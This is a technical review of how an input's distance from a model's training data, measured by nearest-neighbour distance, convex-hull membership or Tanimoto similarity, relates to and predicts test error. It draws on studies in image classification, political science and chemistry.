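# Distance from training data and test error: how it is measured and how well it predicts failure

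## What is measured and why error might rise with distance

Distance from training data measures how much an input to a machine-learning model differs from the examples the model learned from. Researchers compute it mainly to predict where a model is likely to go wrong. The usual setting is supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the correct answers attached to a set of examples (the training set). The test error is the share of wrong answers, or the average size of the mistakes, on a separate set of inputs not used in training.

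Suppose an image classifier learned to name animals from 100,000 labelled photographs and makes few mistakes on new ones. A pencil sketch of a dog has the same subject as thousands of the training photographs, but it has no colour, fur texture or background, so most people would expect the classifier to fail more often on sketches than on photographs. The change from photographs to sketches is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the test data. This shift is severe, whereas a new camera causes a mild one.

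Measuring how much the sketch differs from the photographs requires a representation, the list of numbers that stands for an input in the distance calculation. The simplest representation of an image is its pixel values, and a distance between lists of pixel values is a raw-input distance. Experts in some fields build descriptors by hand, such as the molecular fingerprints chemists use to record the fragments in a molecule. A third option is learned features, the activations of a trained network's hidden layer, usually the last one before the output.

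A distance score is a number that measures how far a test input lies from the training data. The most common is the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the test input to the closest training example. Other methods check whether the input falls inside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training points) or compute a density score, which estimates the density of training examples around the input.

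### The smoothness argument

The simplest reason to expect error to rise with distance is a short piece of algebra, which Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, carry out point by point. Suppose the model answers every training example correctly. Take a test input x and its nearest training example. At the training example the model's answer and the true answer coincide. On the way from there to x, the true answer changes by at most some amount K per unit of distance, and the model's answer by at most some amount K′. The two started out equal, so at x they differ by at most (K + K′) times the distance. If the penalty for a wrong answer also grows by at most some amount P per unit of difference between the two answers, the error at x is at most P × (K + K′) times the distance. With L as shorthand for P × (K + K′), this becomes:

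error at x ≤ L × (distance from x to the nearest training example)

Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if its rate of change is limited, and the smallest valid limit is its Lipschitz constant. Suppose error runs from 0 to 1, the limit L is 0.2, and the model has zero error on its training examples. A new photograph 0.5 units from its nearest neighbour then has an error of at most 0.1, and a sketch 4 units away has an error of at most 0.8. For a sketch 6 units away the ceiling is 1.2, which is higher than any possible error and so doesn't narrow the range.

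The argument needs a training error of zero, which Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, call "not an entirely realistic assumption" even as they rely on it. Ambiguous inputs can also cause errors at zero distance. If nine people in ten label a picture "husky" and one in ten labels it "wolf", a copy of one person's label will disagree with another person's label with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) shows that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example has an expected error of at most a label-noise term of this kind plus L times the expected distance, and more data shrinks only the distance term.

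The argument also assumes that labels change smoothly with distance, and often they don't. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, estimated how abruptly labels change by finding the largest ratio of label difference to image distance across many pairs of images. Typical values were about 0.00025 for radiology datasets and 0.0001 for everyday images, so at the same distance the ceiling on error is about two and a half times higher for the scans. The gap makes sense because a small tumour changes a breast scan's label from healthy to cancerous but leaves most of the image unchanged. Networks also did worse on medical datasets than on natural image datasets of similar size and complexity. Konz and Mazurowski attribute this partly to the more abrupt label changes, but acknowledge that other factors could contribute.

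Smoothness depends on the representation chosen for the inputs. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left may put it far from the original in pixel distance although the animal is the same, while a sketch on white paper may be close in pixels to a photograph of a polar bear in snow. A better representation puts inputs with different correct answers far apart, so that L is small relative to the distances involved. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows that a bound of this type holds for any measure of dissimilarity, but that changing the measure changes both the distances and the Lipschitz constants. A distance of 3 in one representation therefore can't be directly compared with a distance of 3 in another.

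### A ceiling and no floor

The inequality allows a distant input to have a low error. For example, if every image in some region of the representation shows a dog, the classifier can label all of them correctly with a single training example at the region's edge.

The upper bound on error is also often too high to be useful. Sener and Savarese applied the argument to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which images from a large unlabelled pool people should label. They bounded the gap in average loss between the pool and the labelled sample by the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any image in the pool to its nearest labelled image, plus a term that vanishes as the pool grows. Equilbey showed that, when each image has one definite label, such a bound can fall below the worst possible loss only if the covering radius is smaller than the distance between the two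 closest images with different labels, divided by the number of classes. If there are ten classes and the closest images with different labels are a dog and a cat 5 units apart, every image in the pool must be less than 0.5 units from a labelled one.

Equilbey then derives a tighter bound without the division by ten, but its covering-radius form is still uninformative unless the radius is below 5. With a radius that small, copying the label of the nearest labelled image already gives no errors on the pool, because any image with a different label is at least 5 units away. In experiments on two pools of handwritten digits, the bounds that one can compute without the pool's labels were never informative.

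Some researchers replace the ceiling with an estimate. Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, assume that the probability of error grows in proportion to the distance in learned features until it reaches 1 at a radius δ, and stays there. They fitted δ separately for each network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, δ was 0.89 for one network and 0.26 for another. At a distance of 0.5, the fitted model gives an error probability of 56% for the first network and 100% for the second, so a distance means little without the δ for that network.

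### How distance shrinks as the training set grows

If error depends on distance, it matters how much data it takes to bring the training set closer to a typical test input. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, start with a toy model that answers this. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can be divided into s^(−d) cells with sides of length s. With one training example in each cell, the number of examples is n = s^(−d), so s = n^(−1/d). The distance from a random point to the nearest example is proportional to s, and therefore to n^(−1/d). Randomly drawn examples give the same scaling, as long as the test inputs come from the same source.

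The d in this formula is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary. It is often far smaller than the number of coordinates. Photographs of a toy on a turntable, taken under fixed light with a fixed camera, vary in only one direction, the toy's angle, whether each has a thousand pixels or a million. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the intrinsic dimension as the minimum number of degrees of freedom needed to traverse the surface on which the data lie.

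The scaling law can also be used to measure d. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes how to do this by plotting the average nearest-neighbour distance against dataset size on logarithmic scales and reading d from the slope. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, did this for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and found a dimension of about 15. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, they found about 35. They also found that the predicted slope takes more examples to appear when the dimension is higher, so estimates from small datasets may be unreliable.

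The amount of data needed to halve the nearest-neighbour distance grows exponentially with d. The data must increase by a factor k with k^(−1/d) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^d. For d = 20, k is 1,048,576, so the animal classifier would need roughly 105 billion photographs instead of 100,000.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Extra data needed to halve the distance | Effect on distance of doubling the data |
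|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 29% shorter |
| 15 | 32,768 times | 4.5% shorter |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.4% shorter |
| 35 | about 34 billion times | 2.0% shorter |

In practice, error falls faster with more data than the smoothness bound suggests. Spigler and colleagues trained kernel methods, which predict by a weighted comparison with the training examples, and found that error fell roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. With the measured dimensions, the bound would fall only as n^(−0.07) and n^(−0.03). Halving the error on MNIST took about six times as much data, while at the bound's rate it would take about 33,000 times as much.

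Bahri and colleagues explain that when the model, the true answer and the penalty for error are all very smooth, error near a training example grows with the square of the distance or a higher power. If the model is a good piecewise-linear approximation, the power is usually at least four, and error then falls as n^(−4/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data. Their experiments with synthetic data matched 4/d closely, but they describe the relationship as "less clear" for standard image datasets. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) reaches a compatible conclusion for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It describes the slow rate as real for the worst possible data but "overly pessimistic" in general, because without label noise the error begins to fall almost in proportion to 1/n once the sample passes a critical size, which grows exponentially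 with the dimension.

All of this assumes no distribution shift. Adding a hundred billion photographs of animals to the training set might barely reduce the distance from a pencil sketch to its nearest training example.

### How researchers test the relation

Suppose the classifier labels ten test images, numbered from 1 (closest to the training data) to 10 (farthest), and gets images 3, 7, 9 and 10 wrong. Its test error is 40%.

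To make a binned error curve, one groups the inputs by distance and plots each group's average error against its distance. With two bins of five images each, the error is 20% in the closer bin and 60% in the farther bin, so the curve rises.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a larger distance score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, four wrong and six right predictions make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right. If the wrong prediction has the larger distance in 19 of them, the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every wrong prediction has a larger distance than every right one.

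A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate on the inputs a model keeps as it rejects more of those with the worst scores. If the classifier rejects the two farthest images, it gets two of the remaining eight wrong, an error of 25%. If it keeps only the six closest, it gets one wrong, an error of 17%. If it keeps four, the error rises back to 25%, because image 3, which it misclassifies, is still among them and there are fewer correct answers. Curves from small samples often have bumps like this.

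Rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, and it suits comparisons between groups of inputs. Suppose new photographs, photographs from another camera, paintings and sketches lie at increasing average distance from the training set, and their errors are 5%, 12%, 9% and 40%. Five of the six possible pairs have the same order by distance and by error. The exception is the pair of the other camera and the paintings. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

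### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who report that "error grows with distance" may mean that distance ranks individual inputs by their error, that it predicts average error over many inputs, or that it causes error. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

For single inputs, the claim is that the farther of two images is more likely to be misclassified. AUROC and risk-coverage curves test this directly, and both can be poor even when binned error rises with distance. For example, if 1,000 images are near the training data with an error of 8%, and 1,000 are far from it with an error of 12%, error is 50% higher in the far group, and with a sample this large the difference is unlikely to be luck. But a score that only separates near from far has an AUROC of 0.56. Rejecting the entire far half lowers the error only from 10% to 8%, and the classifier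 would have got 88% of the rejected images right.

The claim about averages is that groups of inputs at a greater distance have higher error, or that the distance of a whole test set predicts its error. This can hold even where distance does not predict which inputs within a group have higher error. The evidence from Bisla and colleagues concerns averages, although they start from an assumption about single inputs. They set δ using less than half of the training data, then predicted how test error would fall as the training set grew to full size. The predictions matched well except where data were scarce. Many other rules for single inputs would produce the same average, so the match does not confirm that the probability of error on a given image is proportional to its distance.

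The causal claim is that error would fall if the training set came closer to the input and nothing else changed. Correlations cannot establish this, because something else may cause the error. For example, photographs taken at night may lie far from a training set of daytime pictures and also be hard to make out, for people as well as for networks, in which case darkness would account for much of the error at any distance. Equilbey's experiments come somewhat closer to a causal test, because they keep the pool of images fixed and change its distance to the training set by choosing different examples to label. The covering radius did not consistently rank these choices by the gap in loss that it is supposed to control. On the image pools, choosing examples to reduce the average distance gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, which suggests that the typical distance matters more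 than the largest one. But choosing different examples changes more than distance. A cleaner experiment deletes the training examples most similar to a given test input, retrains the network, and compares the rise in error with the rise after deleting the same number of examples at random.

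## Testing membership in the convex hull of the training data

The smoothness bound depends only on the distance to the nearest training example. An older approach is to check whether an input lies among the training examples or beyond them. Statisticians call prediction among the data interpolation and prediction beyond it extrapolation, and they generally trust interpolation more. With one variable, the boundary is easy to find. If a model learned prices from houses of 50 to 200 square metres, pricing a house of 120 square metres is interpolation and pricing one of 300 is extrapolation. The convex hull extends this idea to any number of variables. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

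### The linear program

The hull contains every weighted average of the training points, so testing whether a point lies inside it means looking for suitable weights. Suppose there are n training points, each with d coordinates, and a test point z. The test goes as follows:

1. Give each training point an unknown weight.
2. Require that no weight is negative.
3. Require that the weights sum to one.
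4. Require that the weighted average of the training points equals z in each of the d coordinates.
5. Run a solver that either finds weights meeting all these conditions or proves that none exist. If they exist, z is in the hull. If they don't, z is outside.

Testing whether a point lies in the convex hull can be written as a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set that function to zero, because any valid set of weights shows that the point is in the hull.

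If the training points are (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), with weights a, b and c, then reproducing the test point (1,1) requires 2b = 1 and 2c = 1, so b and c are both 0.5 and a is 0. These weights are valid, so (1,1) is in the hull (it lies on the edge, which counts as inside). Reproducing (2.1, 0) requires b = 1.05 and c = 0, which leaves a = −0.05 because the weights must sum to 1. Weights can't be negative, so (2.1, 0) is outside.

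The point (1,1) is inside the hull but 1.41 units from its nearest training example, while (2.1, 0) is outside the hull but only 0.1 units from the training example (2,0). If the smoothness bound on error rises by 0.2 per unit of distance from the nearest training example, the bound is 0.28 at (1,1) and 0.02 at (2.1, 0). The hull test and the nearest-neighbour distance therefore give opposite rankings of which prediction is riskier.

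A test point is outside the hull exactly when a flat boundary separates it from all the training points, so an equivalent test is to look for such a boundary. In the example, the coordinates of each training point sum to 2 or less and those of (2.1, 0) sum to 2.1, so the line where the coordinates sum to 2.05 separates (2.1, 0) from the training points. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) used this version to test images.

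The linear program has one unknown for each training example and d + 1 equations. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so its program has 50,000 unknowns and 3,073 equations, and each test image requires solving it again. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Listing the faces of the hull is NP-hard, but the membership test doesn't need them.

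### Measuring the distance to the hull

A yes-or-no answer treats a point just outside the hull like one a long way out. To tell them apart, one can solve a projection problem, which finds the point of the hull closest to the test point. The weights obey the same rules as before, but instead of requiring the weighted average to equal z, one chooses the weights that minimise the squared distance between the two:

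minimise ‖z − (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ)‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training points and α₁ to αₙ their weights. The minimum is zero if z is in the hull. For the test point (2,2) in the example, the closest point of the hull is (1,1), which is 1.41 units away, while the nearest training example is 2 units away. The distance to the hull never exceeds the nearest-neighbour distance, because every training example is in the hull.

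Projection has as many unknowns as the linear program, and its objective involves the whole training set, about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10. Yousefzadeh saved time by solving the problem for part of the training set, then repeatedly adding more images and restarting from the previous solution until all were included. Because the problem is convex, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so the shortcut doesn't affect the final answer. An approximate algorithm was faster and usually estimated the distance well, but its projected images weren't clear enough for the study. The solutions typically use few training images, and for one test image only 26 of the 50,000 contributed to the closest point.

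### Extreme counterfactuals and applicability domains

Political scientists used the hull test well before it became a topic in deep learning. King and Zeng (2006) used it in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* to identify "what if" questions that a dataset cannot answer. An equation fitted to American data could reasonably estimate how much a president's approval would drop if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation also gives an answer for a rise of 200 points, but nothing in the data supports it. A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it is computed as if the equation were right.

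King and Zeng proved an upper bound on how much two models' predictions can differ, and this bound grows with distance from the data. Suppose two models give about the same prediction at the centre of the data, and their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance D from the centre, their predictions can differ by at most about (L₁ + L₂) × D. The algebra resembles that of the smoothness bound, which limits one model's error rather than the difference between two models. Because King and Zeng's result is only an upper bound, two models may still give similar predictions far from the data.

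The convex hull was already a familiar way to judge which questions are too far from the data, but testing membership in it was computationally infeasible until King and Zeng developed a practical method and released free software for it. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) explains why the boundary matters with an example about foreign aid. Suppose the data cover countries that had one or three natural disasters in a year. If aid changes smoothly with the number of disasters, the amount for two disasters is unlikely to be much above or below the amounts for one and three. For four disasters, the same smoothness allows a much wider range of amounts.

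King and Zeng also re-examined an influential study of United Nations peacebuilding and concluded that its central causal claim relied on cases too far from the data. Critics then proposed other measures, which need assumptions that observational data can't test. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng conceded that their measures may be too conservative if those assumptions hold, but argued that researchers are usually not certain of them.

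*Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) reports a simulation with ten training points and a target outside their convex hull. When the true relationship was linear, the estimator that extrapolated linearly with the least restriction had the smallest error. When the relationship was partly non-linear, a little extrapolation reduced the error and a lot increased it. The target was outside the hull in both cases, so a membership test alone could not have distinguished them.

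Chemists use the hull to define a model's applicability domain, the region of inputs in which they expect its error to stay acceptable. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library with 11 such checks, including the hull and the bounding box, which only checks whether each variable is within its own training range. In the triangle example, the point (2,2) passes the bounding-box check because both coordinates run from 0 to 2 in the training set, but it fails the hull test.

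### Test images are almost always outside

Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the corresponding training set. This was true for both pixel values and wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns of different sizes.

On CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. The hull's diameter, the largest distance between any two training images, was 13,621 units, and Yousefzadeh describes the extrapolation as moderate. Comparing the distance with the diameter makes it look small, though, because the diameter is close to the largest distance possible between two images of this size, which is about 14,134 units, the distance from all black to all white. The average distance between two training images was 4,838 units, and the farthest test image was 72% of that distance from the hull. The closest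 pair of training images was 701 units apart.

When all the pixel values were randomly shuffled, the test images still fell outside the hull, but much farther from it. Only distance from the hull therefore distinguished the photographs from noise, since both were outside it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue more generally, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the hull. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The theorem describes a limit and real data don't fill a ball uniformly, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but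 no image dataset comes close to that size.

Images have a much lower intrinsic dimension than their number of pixels, but Balestriero and colleagues show that this doesn't help keep new points in the hull if the data lie on a curved surface. A circle is one-dimensional, but a new point on it is never in the hull of the others, because straight lines between points on the circle run through its interior. The same can happen with photographs of a toy on a turntable, which trace a curve through pixel space as the toy rotates. The dimension that matters is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data. In simulations, the number of examples needed to keep a constant share of new points in the hull grew exponentially with that dimension, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve.

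The paper uses this result to argue against hull membership as an indicator of how well a model generalises. If nearly all test points are outside the hull and current models do very well on them, being outside can't be the reason for their errors. The paper does not compare errors inside and outside the hull, and in pixel space almost no test points would have been inside it.

Being inside the hull in pixel space may not make an image easier to classify. The average of two training photographs, one of a dog and one of a truck, is in the hull, but it looks like a double exposure, which a classifier would not have seen in training. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, moved every CIFAR-10 test image to the closest point of the hull in pixel space, and the network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%.

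The same experiment in learned features had no effect on accuracy. In the network's last hidden layer, which had 64 units, all the test images were again outside the hull. But 78.3% of them were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. For example, a photograph of a cat was at a distance of 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the nearest boundary. The training images that contributed to the closest point in the hull shared the test image's label 78% of the time, compared with 27% in pixel space.

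One image from this study stayed outside the hull after an edit that greatly reduced its distance from it. The original photograph, of a bird with parallel wires above and below it, was 2.14 units from the hull in learned features and 0.37 from a decision boundary. After Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, it was 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from the nearest boundary. This single example doesn't establish how well distance to the hull predicts errors.

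### The answer depends on how many dimensions one keeps

If a set of weights on the training points reproduces a test point in 30 coordinates, it also reproduces the point in any 10 of them. Dropping coordinates can therefore move test points into the hull but never out of it.

Balestriero and colleagues tested hull membership using the learned features of ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. They chose some of the network's 512 features at random and computed the share of test images that fell in the convex hull of the training images on those features.

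| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share also depended on which features were used. For MNIST with 20 features, it varied by about 17 percentage points around its average. In pixel space, the share fell exponentially with the number of pixels kept and was negligible long before that number reached the full image.

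The images and the network are the same in every column of the table. A CIFAR image goes from "almost certainly inside" the hull to "outside" because the researcher kept 30 numbers instead of 10. No single column helps much in predicting errors either, because a score that is the same for every input has an AUROC of 0.5. For the animal classifier, a new photograph and a pencil sketch would both be outside the hull in pixel space.

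The same problem occurs in models that predict the behaviour of atoms. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of these models, notes that the number of points needed to approximate the hull grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test classifies most points as out-of-distribution.

Some recent work still claims that models fail outside the hull. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes this claim about language models, which represent text as points in a high-dimensional space, and attributes a model's failure on an electrical-circuit problem to the problem lying outside the hull of the training examples. In such a space, almost any new task would lie outside the hull, including tasks the model does well, so being outside the hull cannot explain this failure.

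### Hull membership compared with distance

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the conclusion that networks always extrapolate and then tested whether membership matters at all. The study used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test perceptrons and convolutional networks. The perceptrons had three hidden layers, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. The convolutional networks had one to three blocks of filters that scan the image. The last hidden layer of every network had 128 units.

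Two units might each respond most strongly to one position along a line and less strongly to positions farther away. A test input between two training inputs is in their hull on the line. But plotting one unit's activation against the other's gives a curve, and the test input lies off the straight segment between the two training inputs. The inputs may therefore have a simple arrangement in fewer dimensions that is not apparent from the 128 activations.

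To recover that arrangement, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. The input was the 128 activations, and the narrow layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. Bonnasse-Gahot then replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. If accuracy held up, the narrow layer had kept the information the classifier needed. On synthetic data with a known intrinsic dimension, the method recovered the correct dimension.

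On the image datasets, 8 dimensions, and sometimes 4, were enough to match the original accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. With 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, almost all test images were in the convex hull of the training set, and with 16, about half were. So by the hull definition, the networks were mostly interpolating.

Yousefzadeh found all the CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull of the training data in a space of 64 learned features, and Bonnasse-Gahot found almost all of them inside after compressing 128 features to 8 or fewer. These results can both be correct because they use different coordinates for the hull. The choice of coordinates for calculating the hull doesn't affect the classifier's errors.

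The 16-dimensional case allowed a direct comparison because many test images were inside the hull and many were outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the network would classify a test image correctly, based on the image's distance to the nearest training example, whether it was in the hull, and the interaction of the two.

Most of the predictive power came from distance, with images closer to the training set more likely to be classified correctly. For the MNIST perceptrons, being in the hull also raised the chance of a correct answer, but not reliably across the other networks, datasets and distance measures. Membership can look useful partly because images inside the hull were closer to the training set on average than images outside. Both inside and outside the hull, correctly classified images were closer to the training set than misclassified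 ones. The MNIST results and most of the others held for three measures of distance: straight-line distance, cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers), and straight-line distance to the nearest training example of the correct class.

The exception was the perceptrons on CIFAR-10, which departed from this pattern for some of the distance measures. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that this fits the overall account, since these networks performed poorly and better networks showed a stronger link between distance and error. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for using distance as a warning signal, because distance may work least well for poorly performing networks, where a warning is most needed.

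The experiment also has other limits. The logistic regression measures how clearly each variable's effect differs from zero, not how many errors a user would catch with it. The distance to the nearest example of the correct class cannot be used in practice because computing it requires knowing the correct class. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not cover a distribution shift such as the one from photographs to sketches. Still, of the studies described here, this one compares hull membership with distance most directly, and distance was the better predictor.

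### The case for the hull in small tables

The hull test is more useful for tabular data with few variables and many examples, because some test points fall inside the hull and others outside. The result is also easy to interpret, since the variables are measured quantities such as age or temperature. Physicists often have measurements that depend on only two or three quantities. In *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025), a statistical model of subatomic particle measurements did poorly beyond the measured range, so the method makes predictions only inside the hull.

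Barbiero and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They trained three standard classifiers on 109 public datasets, with 2 to 3,758 variables each, and compared F1 scores on test points inside and outside the hull. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Classifier | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
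| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

All three did worse outside the hull, but not by much, and a user who discarded every prediction there would have lost many correct answers. The averages may exaggerate or understate the effect, since a dataset with no test points in the hull contributes only to the outside average. Some datasets had very many variables, and Barbiero and colleagues note that the test becomes useless once there are more variables than training examples. The training points then lie in a flat slice of the space, and a new point almost never falls exactly on it.

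Error outside the hull also depends on the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), two versions of a tree-based model learned the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, plus a little noise, from points with all three variables between 0 and 1. They had similar errors on new points from the same range, but on points with all variables between 1.3 and 2, the standard version's error was substantially higher than the other's. The standard version can't predict values outside the range of its training answers, which ends at about 6, while the true values in the new region start at 7.8. The other version doesn't have this restriction. Such a failure is easier to predict from the hull test and knowledge of the model together than from the hull test alone.

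Even with few variables, the hull can contain large gaps. *Everything all at once* (2025) uses a seven-dimensional hull to check whether hypothetical changes in exposure to seven pesticides go beyond the observed data, but cautions that regions inside the hull may have little or no data. It also measures the share of a proposed change that lies outside the hull. In the triangle example, the move from (0,0) to (2,2) is 2.83 units long and ends 1.41 units from the hull, so the share is 50%.

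*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines an extrapolation point as one outside the range of possible training inputs, but adds that estimation also becomes difficult inside that range where there are few or no examples. Barbiero and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model may predict better for a point just outside the hull but close to known examples, such as (2.1, 0), than for a point inside it where examples are sparse, such as (1, 1).

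## Nearest-neighbour distance in raw inputs and hand-built descriptors

Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example predicts errors better than membership in the convex hull of the training data does. That distance depends on several choices the researcher makes beforehand, and a poor choice can result in the wrong neighbour.

### Computing the distance

The researcher chooses a representation, such as floor area and number of rooms for a house, and then puts the coordinates on a common scale. Suppose a model must price a house of 120 square metres with five rooms, and the training set includes a house of 118 square metres with one room and another of 130 square metres with five. If one square metre counts as much as one room, the one-room house is nearer, at a distance of 4.5 units compared with 10 for the five-room house. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting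 each variable's training average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the variable spreads. With standard deviations of 40 square metres and one room, the one-room house is 4.0 units away and the five-room house only 0.25.

The next choice is the metric, the rule that turns two lists of numbers into one distance. The most common is the Euclidean or straight-line distance between two inputs a and b with p coordinates each:

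d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)²)

Finally, the researcher decides how many neighbours to use. With only one, an outlier in the training set can give a small distance to an input that is far from the rest of the training data. Averaging the distances to the k closest examples reduces that risk.

Many users want the distance turned into a yes-or-no answer. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials* gives a typical rule. The rule uses the average and standard deviation of the distances from every training compound to its k nearest neighbours. The model makes a prediction for a new compound only if that compound's distance from the training data is at most the average plus Z standard deviations, where Z is 0.5 by default. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.6, the default cut-off is 2.3. The rule doesn't use prediction errors, so the cut-off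 shows where the training data become sparse but not how wrong the model is beyond that point.

### Tanimoto distance between molecules

Chemists usually compare molecular fingerprints using Tanimoto distance, and rarely Euclidean distance. Tanimoto distance is the number of fragments found in only one of the two molecules, divided by the number found in at least one. It runs from 0 to 1. Tanimoto similarity is 1 minus the distance.

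A simple kind of fingerprint lists every chain of atoms in the molecule, leaving out hydrogen. For three alcohols, the lists are:

| Molecule | Fragments |
|---|---|
| Methanol | C, O, C–O |
| Ethanol | C, O, C–C, C–O, C–C–O |
| Propanol | C, O, C–C, C–O, C–C–C, C–C–O, C–C–C–O |

Ethanol and propanol have seven different fragments between them, and two of these occur only in propanol, so the distance between the molecules is 2/7, or 0.29. The distance between methanol and propanol is 4/7, or 0.57. If the training set consists of methanol and ethanol, propanol's nearest-neighbour distance is 0.29, and its average distance to the two training molecules is 0.43.

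Methanol and ethanol also differ by two fragments, so their Euclidean distance is 1.41, the same as between ethanol and propanol. Their Tanimoto distance is larger (0.40 versus 0.29) because two differing fragments matter more when there are fewer fragments in total. Fragments absent from both molecules don't affect the Tanimoto distance. This suits fingerprints, because often only a few percent of a fingerprint's entries are non-zero, as Adamczyk and Staniszewski note.

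The most widely used fingerprint, the Morgan fingerprint (also called ECFP), lists each atom's surroundings out to a fixed radius instead of chains of atoms. To keep the calculation manageable, software usually sorts these fragments into 1,024 or 2,048 groups and records which groups occur, so two unrelated fragments can count as the same one.

### Molecules

Drug researchers use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it acts on a biological target. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator* (2004), Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues looked for measures that could distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones in advance. They cross-validated models on 20 in-house sets of molecules with measured activities, training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

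Two measures were useful: the new molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule, and the number of training molecules more similar to it than a chosen cut-off. The models were most accurate for molecules with the highest similarity or the most neighbours. This held for every QSAR method and descriptor the researchers used, even when they computed similarity with a different descriptor from the one used to train the model.

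The trend was weaker when the training molecules were diverse. Among the diverse sets, it appeared stronger where similar structures more often had similar activities, which Sheridan and colleagues judged by plotting differences in activity against differences in structure. This follows from the smoothness argument, in which the upper bound on error rises more steeply with distance where activity changes abruptly with structure.

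Later work found the same pattern with other representations. *MetaTREE, a Novel Database Focused on Metabolic Trees* describes models that predict whether the body will neutralise a compound by attaching a molecule called glutathione to it. The study measured distance using descriptors of three-dimensional shape and grouped the compounds by distance to their nearest neighbour. Accuracy fell as distance grew on both of its datasets.

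According to the review *In silico toxicology*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Dissecting Machine-Learning Prediction of Molecular Activity* (2019) that deep models don't generalise much better than traditional ones and also need an applicability domain. The review describes this as unsurprising because most deep models in the field had been trained on datasets little larger than those used for traditional models. It adds that larger datasets should relax the need for an applicability domain.

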